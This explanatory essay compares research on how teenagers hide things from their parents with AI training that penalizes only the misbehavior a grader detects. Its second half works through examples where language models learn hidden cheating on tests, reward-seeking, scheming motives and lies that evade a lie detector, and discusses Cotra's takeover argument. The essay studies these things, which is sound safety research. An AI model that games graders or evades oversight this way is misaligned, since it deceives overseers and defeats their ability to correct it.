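American television stations once asked parents, "It's 10 o'clock – do you know where your children are?" Psychologists called this kind of attention parental monitoring and defined it as tracking where a child is, who she is with and what she is doing. In *A Historical Overview of the Field*, Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe how the idea that monitoring prevents delinquency spread from researchers to the public and the World Health Organization.

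Most studies, though, had measured what parents knew rather than whether they tracked their children. They had asked teenagers how much their parents "really know" about their friends and free time, or asked the parents themselves. Suppose three fathers all know that their daughters spent Saturday at the lake. One phoned another parent, one asked his daughter, and the third heard about it because his daughter told him without being asked. All three get the same score for monitoring, although the third did none. A fourth father who asks every evening and hears "nothing much" scores lower than any of them.

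Older studies found less delinquency among adolescents whose parents knew more about their lives. This suggests that watching reduces delinquency if parents learned what they knew by watching, but if their children told them, it may only mean that teenagers with little to hide are more willing to talk.

### The Swedish surveys

In *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds and their parents, and separately measured three possible sources of the parents' knowledge. The first was disclosure, or what the teenagers told their parents. The second was solicitation, or parents asking for information. The third was control, or rules requiring teenagers to get permission or say where they are going.

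Researchers still use these scales. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* measures disclosure with questions such as whether teenagers like to tell their parents what they did in the evening, and measures parents' asking with questions such as how often parents want to know what happened in the teenagers' free time. *The Role of the Family's Emotional Climate* measures control with questions such as whether teenagers need permission to stay out late on a weekday.

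Parents knew what their children did mainly because the children told them. Disclosure also had the closest link with less rule-breaking and less contact with the police. According to the Swedish-language summary *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001), this was true for boys and girls, in both parents' and children's answers, and whether or not the children had problems. In a second paper from 2000, Kerr and Stattin reported that disclosure predicted adolescents' general adjustment better than asking or control did.

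Parental control was related to better adjustment only when the researchers compared teenagers who felt equally controlled. Rules may therefore do some good while feeling controlled does some harm, so a comparison that ignores how controlled teenagers feel shows little of either effect.

Other researchers later replicated the main finding in a more ethnically diverse American sample. Nancy Darling and her colleagues found much the same in the United States, Chile and the Philippines. Parents knew about things their children had told them but often not about things their children had concealed, even when the parents had tried to find out.

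Kerr and Stattin described the disclosure scale as a measure of voluntary disclosure, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one question was about willingness. A girl who reports on her evening because her mother insists could also get a high score. Other questions were about keeping secrets, such as whether teenagers hide a lot from their parents about their nights and weekends. Teenagers who break rules have more to hide, so the scale would be linked to delinquency even if disclosure had no effect on behavior.

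A single survey also can't show what came first, so Kerr, Stattin and William Burk (2010) followed Swedish adolescents over two years. Adolescents' disclosure predicted how much their parents knew later, but parents' own efforts to find out did not. In the final report on *Bortom föräldraskap*, a project funded from 2005, Kerr also found that more monitoring did not predict less delinquency over time. When children behaved badly, especially at home, parents seemed to respond by monitoring them less and withdrawing emotionally.

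Loes Keijsers and her colleagues followed Dutch families while the children were 13 to 16, and found that parents relaxed their control as their children became more delinquent and told them less. These parents may have been giving up on difficult teenagers. If so, the least monitored teenagers would be the most delinquent even if monitoring did nothing. Research on spanking has the same problem of reverse causation, except that those parents respond to bad behavior by spanking more rather than by relaxing control.

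### Asking and rules may still help

Critics of the Swedish work replied that parents' questions might get teenagers to talk. Suppose a mother hears about two more of her daughter's outings a month because she starts asking about her evenings. A statistician who compares only mothers whose daughters tell them the same amount will conclude that asking adds nothing, because the comparison removes the extra telling that the questions produced.

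Some evidence supports this reply. Vieno et al. (2009) describe a study by Bart Soenens and colleagues in which children told more to parents who monitored them and set rules, and these parents knew more as a result. Everri, Mancini and Fruggeri (2016), in *Disentangling parental monitoring*, also found that asking was correlated with disclosure, and that a model in which both improved family communication fitted their data better than the reverse. But a better fit doesn't establish which came first, since a mother may ask more questions because her daughter likes answering them.

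In 2004, Anne Fletcher, Laurence Steinberg and a colleague, whose earlier work Kerr and Stattin had criticized, reanalyzed their American data. As Brown and Bakken (2010) recount, they renamed their old measure "parental knowledge" and added one of how much parents tried to find out. They argued that monitoring increases knowledge and so reduces delinquency. But they had measured monitoring and knowledge at the same time, so the new analysis had the same weakness as the first Swedish one.

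The meta-analysis by Liu, Chen and Brown (2020) compares parents' efforts to find out what their children do with what the children choose to tell them. Parents who ask more questions or set more rules tend to know more, but parents' knowledge is most closely associated with how much their children disclose. This fits either side's account, since disclosure would be the strongest predictor even if parents' questions prompted some of it.

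More recent studies compare each family with itself over time, as the fixed-effects studies of spanking did with each child. They test whether an adolescent tells her parents more than usual after they ask more than usual, so differences between talkative and quiet families can't explain the link between asking and telling.

*Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* (2019) applied this method to Swedish families. Its main results give something to each side:

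| When this rose above the family's usual level | What tended to follow |
|---|---|
| Parents' asking | More disclosure and less control, but no change in delinquency |
| Parents' control | Less delinquency |
| The adolescent's disclosure | More asking and less delinquency |
| The adolescent's delinquency | Less disclosure |

Parents' asking and adolescents' telling seem to encourage each other. Teena Willoughby and Chloe Hamza found in 2011 that Canadian high-school students told their parents more when the parents asked more and set more rules. However, *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* describes their analysis as mixing differences between families with changes within them.

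The last row supports the idea that teenagers tell their parents less when they have something to hide. A girl who has started shoplifting confides less in her parents, who then have fewer chances to step in, so the shoplifting and the secrecy could each make the other worse.

The result for control is harder to reconcile with Stattin and Kerr's original argument, and it has some support from other studies. In *Structural relations between sources of parental knowledge, feelings of being overly controlled*, a survey of 1,520 Swedish adolescents aged about 13, both disclosure and control contributed to what parents knew, but asking did not. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort* also reports that rules help prevent criminal behavior. But these Swedish findings come from overlapping research on the same generation of children, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

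Control may also work partly through disclosure. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* defines rule-setting as requiring adolescents to tell their parents where they go, who they go with and what they do. If a girl needs permission to go to a party, the rule makes her tell her parents about it, but they still depend on her to say truthfully who will be there.

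Rules can have other drawbacks. A Swedish study by Fumiko Kakihara and colleagues found that rules predicted less rule-breaking but also lower self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring made adolescents feel overcontrolled, which predicted more rule-breaking. Another study found that younger adolescents with more monitoring rules tended to choose friends who were more delinquent, while some older ones chose friends who were less delinquent.

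Asking also seems to help some teenagers more than others. Robert Laird and colleagues found that American mothers' questions predicted less delinquency among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised or who doubted their parents' right to set rules. But the overview of the Swedish cohort reports that asking can make outcomes worse for adventurous teenagers and those who get on badly with their parents. The groups in the two studies differ, but teenagers who reject their parents' authority probably overlap somewhat with those who get on badly with them. It is therefore too early to advise parents of such teenagers either to ask more or to stop asking.

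### How much does disclosure itself matter?

A girl who likes her parents will probably tell them more and care more about their rules. *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships* treats disclosure partly as a measure of the quality of the relationship. If so, getting her to report her movements without improving the relationship might change very little.

Personality could also explain the link. In the American study that repeated the Swedish finding, disclosure, asking and parental knowledge generally no longer predicted delinquency once the researchers took the adolescents' personalities into account. Impulsiveness, for example, may make a boy more likely to steal and less likely to think of telling his parents where he has been.

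But parents' knowledge probably helps, and isn't just a by-product of having a well-behaved child. One study followed the children of a nationally representative sample of American women. Children whose mothers knew more about their friends at 12 or 13 were less likely to be among the most delinquent at 16 or 17, even after allowing for their delinquency at the earlier age. The adjustment was presumably imperfect, as in the studies of spanking, so this is only moderate evidence that knowing helps.

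Nearly all of these studies also rely on self-reports. Kapetanovic and Boson (2020), in *Discrepancies in parents' and adolescents' reports on parent-adolescent communication*, found that parents overestimate how much they and their children communicate. A mother whose daughter conceals things well will report that she knows a great deal. Asking the daughter avoids that error but creates another, because a girl who is annoyed with her parents may say both that she tells them nothing and that they know nothing. Her mood would then strengthen the apparent link between what she tells them and what they know.

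### What adolescents think is their parents' business

Judith Smetana, a psychologist at the University of Rochester, asks adolescents what parents may legitimately make rules about. They tend to accept rules about safety or harming other people, but object to rules about matters they consider personal, such as clothes or friends. If a mother makes rules about something her daughter considers personal, the daughter is more likely to resist and to undermine her mother's attempts to find out about it.

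Parents and adolescents often disagree about what parents may ask. A mother who is worried about her daughter's safety may think it reasonable to ask about her boyfriend, while the daughter finds the question intrusive because she considers whom she sees her own business.

Chan (2015) found that adolescents who got on well with their mothers and those who took part in less antisocial behavior were more inclined to tell their parents about their friends, partly because they thought their parents had more of a right to know. But a girl who steals with her friends has a motive to decide that her parents have no right to know about them, so she may believe this because she already wants to keep them secret.

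Avoiding punishment is only one motive for keeping quiet. American adolescents told Tilton-Weaver and Marshall that they shared information when they thought their parents had authority over the matter or when they might need their parents' help. Some answered only if asked. Others left out details that seemed unnecessary, or did so to avoid unwanted control. By contrast, some Chilean adolescents told their parents virtually everything, including some whose parents didn't actively monitor them.

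Secrecy is an imperfect measure of how much adolescents conceal misbehavior. A boy who doesn't tell his parents which girl he likes is keeping something private, while one who doesn't tell them he has been drinking is probably covering up a forbidden act. Both would count as secretive on a questionnaire that only measures whether adolescents hide things from their parents. If secrecy rises with age, part of the increase may come from a normal wish for privacy.

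Teenagers can also hide things without telling a lie. Most think lying is unacceptable in general, but judge avoiding a subject or leaving something out less harshly. The children who peeked at a toy had to answer a direct question, so they could only lie or confess. A teenager who truthfully tells her parents that she went to Anna's house, but not that Anna's parents were away, can hide this from them and still think of herself as honest.

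### Searching rooms and tracking phones

A parent who can't get answers might read a diary or listen at a door. *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (Skyler Hawk and colleagues, 2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents for three years. When adolescents reported more invasion of their privacy by their parents, both mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later.

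The adolescents' growing secrecy partly explained why mothers knew less, but not why fathers did, so something else must explain that. The result is also open to doubt because worried parents snoop, and a worried mother may rate her own knowledge lower because she has noticed that something is wrong. She might know as much as before but feel less sure of it.

The medical site Omnicuris describes a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues in which 146 Chinese young people answered questions every day for a month. They were more secretive on days when they felt their mothers had intruded more than usual. The increase was smaller among those who felt a stronger duty to help their families. The answers about secrecy and intrusion came from the same day, so a mother may have pried because her child was being secretive.

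The same study found that when young people told their mothers more than usual, they reported more intrusion the next day. Perhaps what they had said made their mothers curious or worried. If a girl mentions a party and her mother goes through her messages the next day, she has learned that mentioning parties leads to prying, even though nobody has punished her.

Phones let parents track a teenager without asking her anything. *Parental Monitoring in the Digital Age* (2024) lists surveillance, along with rules and questions, among the ways parents try to keep up with their children's media use. In *Tracking Teens*, Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2025) examine how Dutch parents use digital surveillance, which they describe in the title of their accompanying scientific paper as overprotection "going digital".

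A father with a location app can learn where his daughter's phone is by watching, which partly answers Stattin and Kerr's objection. It doesn't show whether she has the phone with her, who she is with or whether she is drinking. If she resents the app and stops talking to him, he could know more about her location and less about everything else. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall still list it as an open question whether adolescents find tracking apps invasive. The answer may depend on whether the family agreed on the app beforehand or the daughter discovered it by accident.

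Leaving teenagers alone isn't clearly better. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?* surveyed 519 Americans aged 12 to 17. Depending on the topic, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more. These adolescents told their parents less and took more risks than those who were satisfied with how much their parents monitored them. They may have taken their parents' inattention as a lack of interest, or their parents may already have given up on them.

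### How parents take bad news

Tilton-Weaver, Kerr and colleagues (2010) studied what happens after teenagers tell their parents something. They surveyed 982 young people three times and asked how their parents had reacted to earlier disclosures. Those whose parents had reacted badly came to feel more controlled by them and less close to them, and these feelings predicted more secrecy and less disclosure. Good reactions predicted feeling closer to parents and then telling them more.

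The strength of these links depended on the young people's personalities, including psychopathic traits such as callousness. Parents also react to what their children do, and a father is more likely to shout about a stolen car than about a late bus. Since nobody assigned the reactions at random, the teenagers who faced the worst ones may have had the most to hide later on. Kerr's project found that angry outbursts and coldness also predicted increases in delinquency, but that finding has the same weakness.

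Still, a simple calculation shows why a bad reaction would discourage telling. Let *P* again be the harm from the punishment, *q* the chance that a girl's parents find out some other way, and *B* what she gains by telling them, such as help, relief or their trust. If she tells them, she suffers *P* but gains *B*. If she says nothing, she suffers *qP* on average. She is better off telling them only if *B* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *P*.

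If an adolescent's parents would find out about one incident in five without being told, a punishment of 10 gives her an expected punishment of 2 for staying silent and 10 for telling them. Telling them therefore has to be worth more than 8 to her. With a punishment of 2, that threshold falls to 1.6. An extra penalty for hiding things would help a little, but her parents could impose it only in the one case in five that they discover. Unlike the young children who peeked, she can avoid punishment by not bringing it up.

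Suppose a teenager drinks at ten parties in a year. Her parents discover two of these themselves and she tells them about four others, so they know about six. Then they react furiously to one of her admissions. The next year she again drinks at ten parties and her parents again discover two, but she tells them about only one other, so they know about three. Because they know about half as many as before, they may well conclude that their anger reduced her drinking.

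In this example, the parents lost more information than they had ever gained by watching. That loss is the main point that research on disclosure adds to the case against harsh punishment. It matters most when the children are adolescents, because their parents can check less for themselves, and when punishment follows an admission rather than a discovery. A girl who loses her phone because a neighbor saw her drinking learns to avoid the neighbor. If she loses it because she called her father for a ride home, she may not call him next time.

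The evidence doesn't establish that parents must let every admission go unpunished. A bad reaction in these surveys covers more than punishment, since a parent can be cold or contemptuous without imposing a penalty. When a daughter calls her father for a ride, he might pick her up without a lecture and calmly tell her the next day that she has to stay home on Saturday. The surveys can't show how the ride, his calm and the lost Saturday would each affect whether she calls him again. A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning some parents to learn to respond calmly while keeping their usual penalties, and others to drop the penalties for anything their children admit.

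## Is a training penalty on an AI model like punishing a child?

Companies that train AI models also penalize misbehavior, and like the parents of a teenager, they can penalize only what they detect. The models discussed here are language models, programs that learn from an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. If it takes off points for cheating, the penalty is detection-contingent, meaning that the model loses points only when the grader detects the cheating.

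Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that sorts dates, and a grader checks the program with tests. The model can write a program that works. It can also cheat by deleting the tests, which the grader detects, or by writing a program that recognizes the test dates and prints stored answers, which the grader doesn't detect.

### How scores change a model

In each round of training, the model produces several outputs for the same task, which researchers call sampling, and the grader scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, with bigger adjustments for scores further from the average. These adjustments change the model's policy, its learned tendency to produce each possible output in a given situation.

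The formula behind this is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[(r − b) × ∇ log π(a | x)]

Here *x* is the task, *a* is an output, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces *a* when given *x*. The output's score, or reward, is *r*, and *b* is the average reward. Researchers call *r* − *b* the advantage. A model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and ∇ is the direction to move them that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. *E* is an average over outputs, and *J* is the reward the model earns on average. The software moves the parameters a small step in the direction ∇*J*, then samples new outputs.

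Suppose the model writes an honest program 70% of the time, cheats blatantly 25% and cheats undetected 5%. Honest programs get an average reward of 1, because some fail the tests. Blatant cheating gets −1, and undetected cheating gets 2 because it always passes. The average reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.05 × 2 = 0.55.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
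| Honest work | 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.315 |
| Blatant cheating | 25% | −1 | −1.55 | −0.388 |
| Hidden cheating | 5% | 2 | 1.45 | 0.073 |

Each time the model samples a hidden cheat, the update strengthens it about three times as much as it would strengthen an honest program. This grader rewards the cheating it misses, whereas a parent who doesn't notice a stolen biscuit doesn't reward the child for taking it.

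But the model samples honest programs 14 times as often, so at first they gain more in total. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, analyzes a simplified policy in which each option has its own score, and a higher score makes it more likely. On average, an update changes that score by the option's probability times its advantage. Repeating this with the numbers above, and a step size of 1, gives:

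| Updates so far | Honest work | Blatant cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 81% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 7 | 92% | 4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| 33 | 47% | 2% | 51% |
| 40 | 8% | 1% | 91% |

Hidden cheating becomes slightly rarer at first, because honest work gains probability so quickly that it takes all that blatant cheating loses and a little from hidden cheating. After about 15 updates, the average reward passes 1. Honest work now earns less than the average, so each update makes it less likely. A developer who counts only the cheating that the grader detects sees it fall from 25% to 1% and might well call the training a success, although the model now cheats more than 90% of the time.

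### When honest work wins

The result depends on whether the model ever tries the hidden cheat. If the model cheats this way 5% of the time, a batch of eight samples still has a 66% chance of containing no hidden cheats. If it does so with a chance of one in a million per output, and training samples only 100,000 outputs, the model will probably never produce a hidden cheat, and training will settle on honest work. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that the reward can only evaluate behavior the model explores.

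The outcome also depends on whether hidden cheating earns more reward than honest work. If both earned 1, they would have the same advantage, and the more common one would gain more from each update. Geodesic proves that, in the simplified policy, the more common of two equally rewarded options keeps increasing its lead. A penalty for blatant cheating would then make a mostly honest model even more honest, even if the grader never detected hidden cheating.

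In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack always gets full reward. If hacking is rare enough at the start, the model learns the honest approach first, but with enough further training it switches to the hack. When each update uses only a few samples, some runs that would be expected to stay honest throughout training sample the hack early by chance and learn it.

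These calculations treat the three options as separate, but real models use many of the same parameters for all of them. A penalty for deleting tests could therefore also make hidden cheating less likely, if both depend on something like a general willingness to cheat. Or it could make hidden cheating more likely, if the model instead learns to hide its cheating more carefully.

### Learning without fear or foresight

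The girl in the earlier example weighed her chances of getting caught, and Solomon's puppies held back because they were afraid. A training update doesn't require fear or foresight. The model usually never sees its score, and the software makes some outputs more likely. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post about how reward shapes models, describes how a model could learn to exploit a badly designed reward without planning to. The model occasionally exploits the reward by chance, training makes that more common, and this repeats until the model does it reliably.

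Natural selection works in much the same way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, also describes how traits spread during training. For any trait visible in a model's outputs, such as flattery, the change in its average level is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov, the covariance, is positive when outputs that show more of the trait tend to become more likely. A trait can therefore spread because it tends to occur in outputs that score well, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. If no output shows the trait, it can't spread or decline.

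Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the four options. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. When the training hints were right at least half of the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following a hint that is right half of the time earns more reward than guessing among four options.

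Admissions could disappear in the same way. If a grader catches more of the shortcuts a model mentions than of those it leaves out, outputs that mention a shortcut will score worse on average. Training will then make admissions rarer, even if the developer wanted more of them. The teenagers whose parents reacted badly had at least some idea why they were telling their parents less, whereas the model may have none.

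### What a trainer can do that a parent can't

The small experiment with the hints used 12,800 scored answers, from 100 updates with 16 questions each and eight answers to each question. Large training runs use far more. A child whose parents corrected her five times a day would need seven years to receive 12,800 corrections.

A trainer also chooses every task and records everything the model writes. The trainer can save a copy of a model, train it in two different ways and compare the results. Talwar and Lee couldn't erase the children's memory of the first session and test them again, or find out what the pupils of the harsh school would have been like at the mild one. But a complete record of what a model writes doesn't help if nobody can tell which of its programs cheat.

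Training a model can also change much more than the act that earned the score. Moffitt found no studies of whether the effect of punishment spreads to similar acts, but OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in many others. Improvements can spread too. When OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness into a broader training run, the model also improved on tests of deception and harmful advice that were not part of the training.

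In Grusec and Goodnow's account, a child internalizes a rule only if she understands her parent's message and then accepts it. Trainers seem to have an advantage with acceptance, because an update changes a model's parameters whether or not the model accepts anything, but neither the score nor the update contains the message. For example, a score of −1 for deleting the tests is compatible with "don't cheat", "don't delete files" and "don't do anything the grader checks for".

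Children begin with little idea of how adults catch them, whereas a language model has already processed many stories about thieves, exams and people who behave well only while someone is watching, and may have read about AI training as well. Schoen, who works on deceptive AI at Apollo Research, reports that in many training tasks models reason about a grader and search for one. *RL creates split personas* raises the possibility that models behave differently depending on whether they think a program or another model is grading them. This would resemble the case of the girl who learned that her father's presence was a cue.

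A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from a new reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small programs to find a colored shape in a maze, then trained many of them to find a different one. They drew on a theory of animal conditioning that Robert Rescorla helped develop. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. When the two targets had the same color, the program learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. These programs are far simpler than language models, but the result suggests that a penalty may affect models with different training histories differently, as a scolding does with fearful and fearless toddlers.

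### More honest or more careful?

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra made an influential argument that penalties could teach a model not to get caught. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, on many kinds of tasks, with people scoring its work. People make mistakes and like to hear good news, so a model that worked out what its graders would reward could outscore one that was always honest. If the company caught Alex deceiving someone and gave it a low score, Alex might become more honest, but Cotra thought it might instead wait to misbehave until people could no longer notice or correct it.

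A 2021 essay by Cotra compares people who train AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't easily tell an honest candidate from one who says whatever will get them the job. In Talwar's experiment, an adult was judging children, and could catch most 3- and 4-year-old liars by asking what the toy was. As models improve, their graders may lose that advantage and become more like the eight-year-old.

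Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to such worries in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They pointed out that parents can influence a child's brain only from the outside, whereas trainers can read and change every parameter in a model. They also argued that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the parameters, would tend to break up a secret plan to do harm, because it could improve the model's score by repurposing the parts that produced the plan.

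The two sides disagree mainly about whether hidden bad intentions lower a model's score. Geodesic illustrates the problem with a policy that contains three ways of thinking. The first usually fails at the task, the second succeeds because it aims to do the task well, and the third succeeds just as often because it aims for reward. Outside training, the third usually fails to do what people want. Geodesic trained the policy from three starting points, with different shares of the second and third. The scores improved identically in all three runs, but only the model that began with more of the second behaved well outside training.

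Access to every parameter doesn't help much here, because the update depends on the scores, and both motives get the same scores. A trainer would need some other way to tell the motives apart, such as examining the model's internal workings. But Belrose and Pope's argument is stronger if a hidden motive lowers the score. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might score slightly worse in training because a schemer would sometimes misbehave there too. Even a small difference in scores could gradually favor the honest motive. A penalty for detected cheating would help in the same way, as long as hidden motives sometimes lead to cheating that the grader notices.

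In 2022, Alex Turner questioned whether trained models would care about reward at all. His *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that reward shapes the computations that lead to good scores, and that none of those computations need to involve the idea of reward. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes Turner's example of an AI that learns to grab trash whenever it appears near the center of its view. This AI has learned a habit rather than a wish for reward, and a penalty would weaken the habit without teaching the AI anything about avoiding penalties.

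*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* later tried to reconcile these views. It points out that habits of the kind Turner describes, a desire for reward and an unrelated long-term goal could all produce behavior that scores well, so which one training produces also depends on how likely each was to begin with. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives similar to a desire for reward are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

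### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

A model is reward-seeking if it acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards rather than on what users or developers want. Turner was right that a model can learn to score well without being reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training task. But the post also reports that reward-seeking reasoning has since emerged in training without anyone trying to produce it, and uses a simple mathematical model to work out when that should happen.

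In this model, each attempt at a task uses either thinking about the reward or a skill specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and training favors whichever earns more reward. With only one kind of task, reward-seeking wins if it works better from the start or improves much faster.

When there are many kinds of tasks, how much a skill or habit improves depends largely on how far practice at one task helps with the others. Knowing how to sort dates may be little use for summarizing a contract, but a habit of asking what the grader will check could help with both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one round of practice at a task improves this habit by 1 unit for that task and by 0.1 for every other. With 101 kinds of tasks, one round of practice at each would improve the habit by 11 units for every task, compared with 1 unit for a skill that doesn't transfer.

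Training on more varied tasks can therefore lead reward-seeking to prevail even if it is rare at first. If a model's initial tendency to seek reward is a tenth as strong, the number of different tasks needed for reward-seeking to prevail rises by a roughly constant factor. This assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do.

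Both assumptions are open to question. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The commenter also argued that reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it still requires the specific skills, since a model that knows what the grader rewards must still be able to write the program. *Physics of RL* calls some of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help the model improve in the other.

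Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a more formal theory in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They introduce a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on several kinds of training. The theory predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

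Evidence on whether ordinary training makes models more reward-seeking is mixed. In experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI, versions of a model from later in training favored the grader more, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

The theory also applies to good habits. Checking one's work carefully helps with many kinds of tasks, so varied training should favor it too. Whether a model learns to check its work or to guess what the grader will check depends partly on how often the grader rewards the wrong thing. If hidden cheating scores 2 and honest work scores 1 on task after task, thinking about the grader raises the model's score on all of them. If graders miss very little, thinking about them gives the model hardly any advantage, and more varied training would do little to spread the habit.

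## When only detected misbehavior is penalized, does a model stop or evade?

The date-sorting model in the earlier example ended up cheating because its grader gave top marks to the cheating it missed. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran a similar test on real language models, with lies instead of cheating. Some models became honest, and others learned to tell lies the lie detector missed.

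### Training with a lie detector

Developers often train a model on people's choices between two answers to the same question. People sometimes prefer a lie because they don't recognize it, and having experts check every answer would cost too much. Cundy and Gleave studied a compromise in which a lie detector screens the answers and experts check only the ones it flags.

The researchers assembled about 65,000 conversations in which someone asks an AI assistant about facts that appear in its instructions. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has a truthful answer and a lie, defined narrowly as an answer that contradicts the facts in the conversation.

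The detector was a simple statistical formula that estimated from a model's internal activity whether an answer was a lie. The researchers fitted it to 5% of the conversations. They could adjust it to flag more lies, though it would then flag more truthful answers too. This let them compare detection rates from about 50% to nearly 100%.

A formula stood in for the human judges. An unflagged lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a flagged lie −1. If *T* is the value of the truth and *L* the value of the lie, the chance that the judge chose the lie was:

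e^L / (e^L + e^T)

The judge therefore chose an unflagged lie over the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie 12% of the time. (The original paper gives the second figure as 5%, which doesn't fit its formula.) Cundy and Gleave then trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the judge's choices. They used its predictions as scores to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by reinforcement learning.

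The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector flagged 95% of the lies in the training data, and in 93% when the detector flagged 57%. The lying rate rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once detection fell below roughly 70 to 75%, although elsewhere in the paper the turning point is nearer 60%. Another language model labeled which answers were lies and agreed with human judges 91% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 8% and 93% is far too big for labeling errors to explain.

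### Why lying won when most lies were caught

If the detector flags a share *p* of all lies, the average lie earns:

*p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2 − 3*p*

On average, a lie earns more than the truth, which earns 1, only if the detection rate *p* is below 1/3. At a detection rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1. A model that told the same mix of lies as the training data would earn much more by telling the truth, yet at about this rate the models began to lie almost all the time.

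But the model can learn to tell lies that are flagged less often than average. During training, it generates eight answers to each question, and the reward model gives higher scores to lies that resemble the unflagged ones. Before long, the model mostly tells lies that the detector tends to miss, and *p* for those lies is well below 70%. If the detector flags only 5% of them, their average reward is 1.85, even though the detector still flags 70% of the lies in the original data.

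This fits what Cundy and Gleave observed. The detector used in training missed nearly all of the dishonest models' lies, so a developer who relied on it would have thought lying had almost disappeared. A stricter setting would have caught many of those lies but also flagged truthful answers more often.

High detection rates seem to work because they leave the reward model few unflagged lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 conversations used in this stage, a detector that flags 70% of lies misses about 17,600, and one that flags 95% misses about 2,900. With so few examples, the reward model can't learn to tell unflagged lies from flagged ones, so it gives nearly all lies a low score. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the true values instead of the judge's choices, it learned the difference more easily, and the detector had to catch more lies before the trained model became honest.

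They doubt this explains everything. As the detection rate rose from 70% to 88%, that reward model's success at recognizing unflagged lies fell only from about 55% to 35%, while lying fell from about 90% to 25%. A tipping point may account for some of the difference, since a small change in the scores can decide whether lies or truthful answers spread.

The calculation with the average lie would be right if the checks were random, because then any kind of lie could be caught. Lying would do worse than honesty whenever experts checked more than a third of the answers.

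But random checks take a lot of experts' time. Cundy and Gleave consider a case in which one answer in ten is a lie and experts can examine 15% of the answers. If they choose answers at random, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, which is more than the reward for the truth. If they use the same effort to train a detector and check what it flags, they can catch 80% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie falls to −0.4. The detector makes much better use of the experts' time, but its misses are predictable enough that a model can learn which lies will get past it.

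### Exploration and drift

A model can learn which lies escape detection only if it gets to try them. Cundy and Gleave also used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the chosen answer in each pair over the rejected one, without the model trying answers of its own. Lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. When the detector flagged 82% of lies, the model lied in 15% of its answers.

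The models trained this way seem to have learned roughly how often the judge preferred lies, but not which lies to tell. At a detection rate of 80%, the judge chooses the lie in 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 73% = 24% of pairs. A model that copied that rate would lie about a quarter of the time. Llama had lied in about 22% of its answers before this training, so a rate just under 25% means that the method did little harm, not that it taught honesty. Developers also have a reason to use methods that let models explore, because these usually produce better models.

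Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers mainly use to keep the writing sensible. The training then maximizes:

*R* − β × *D*

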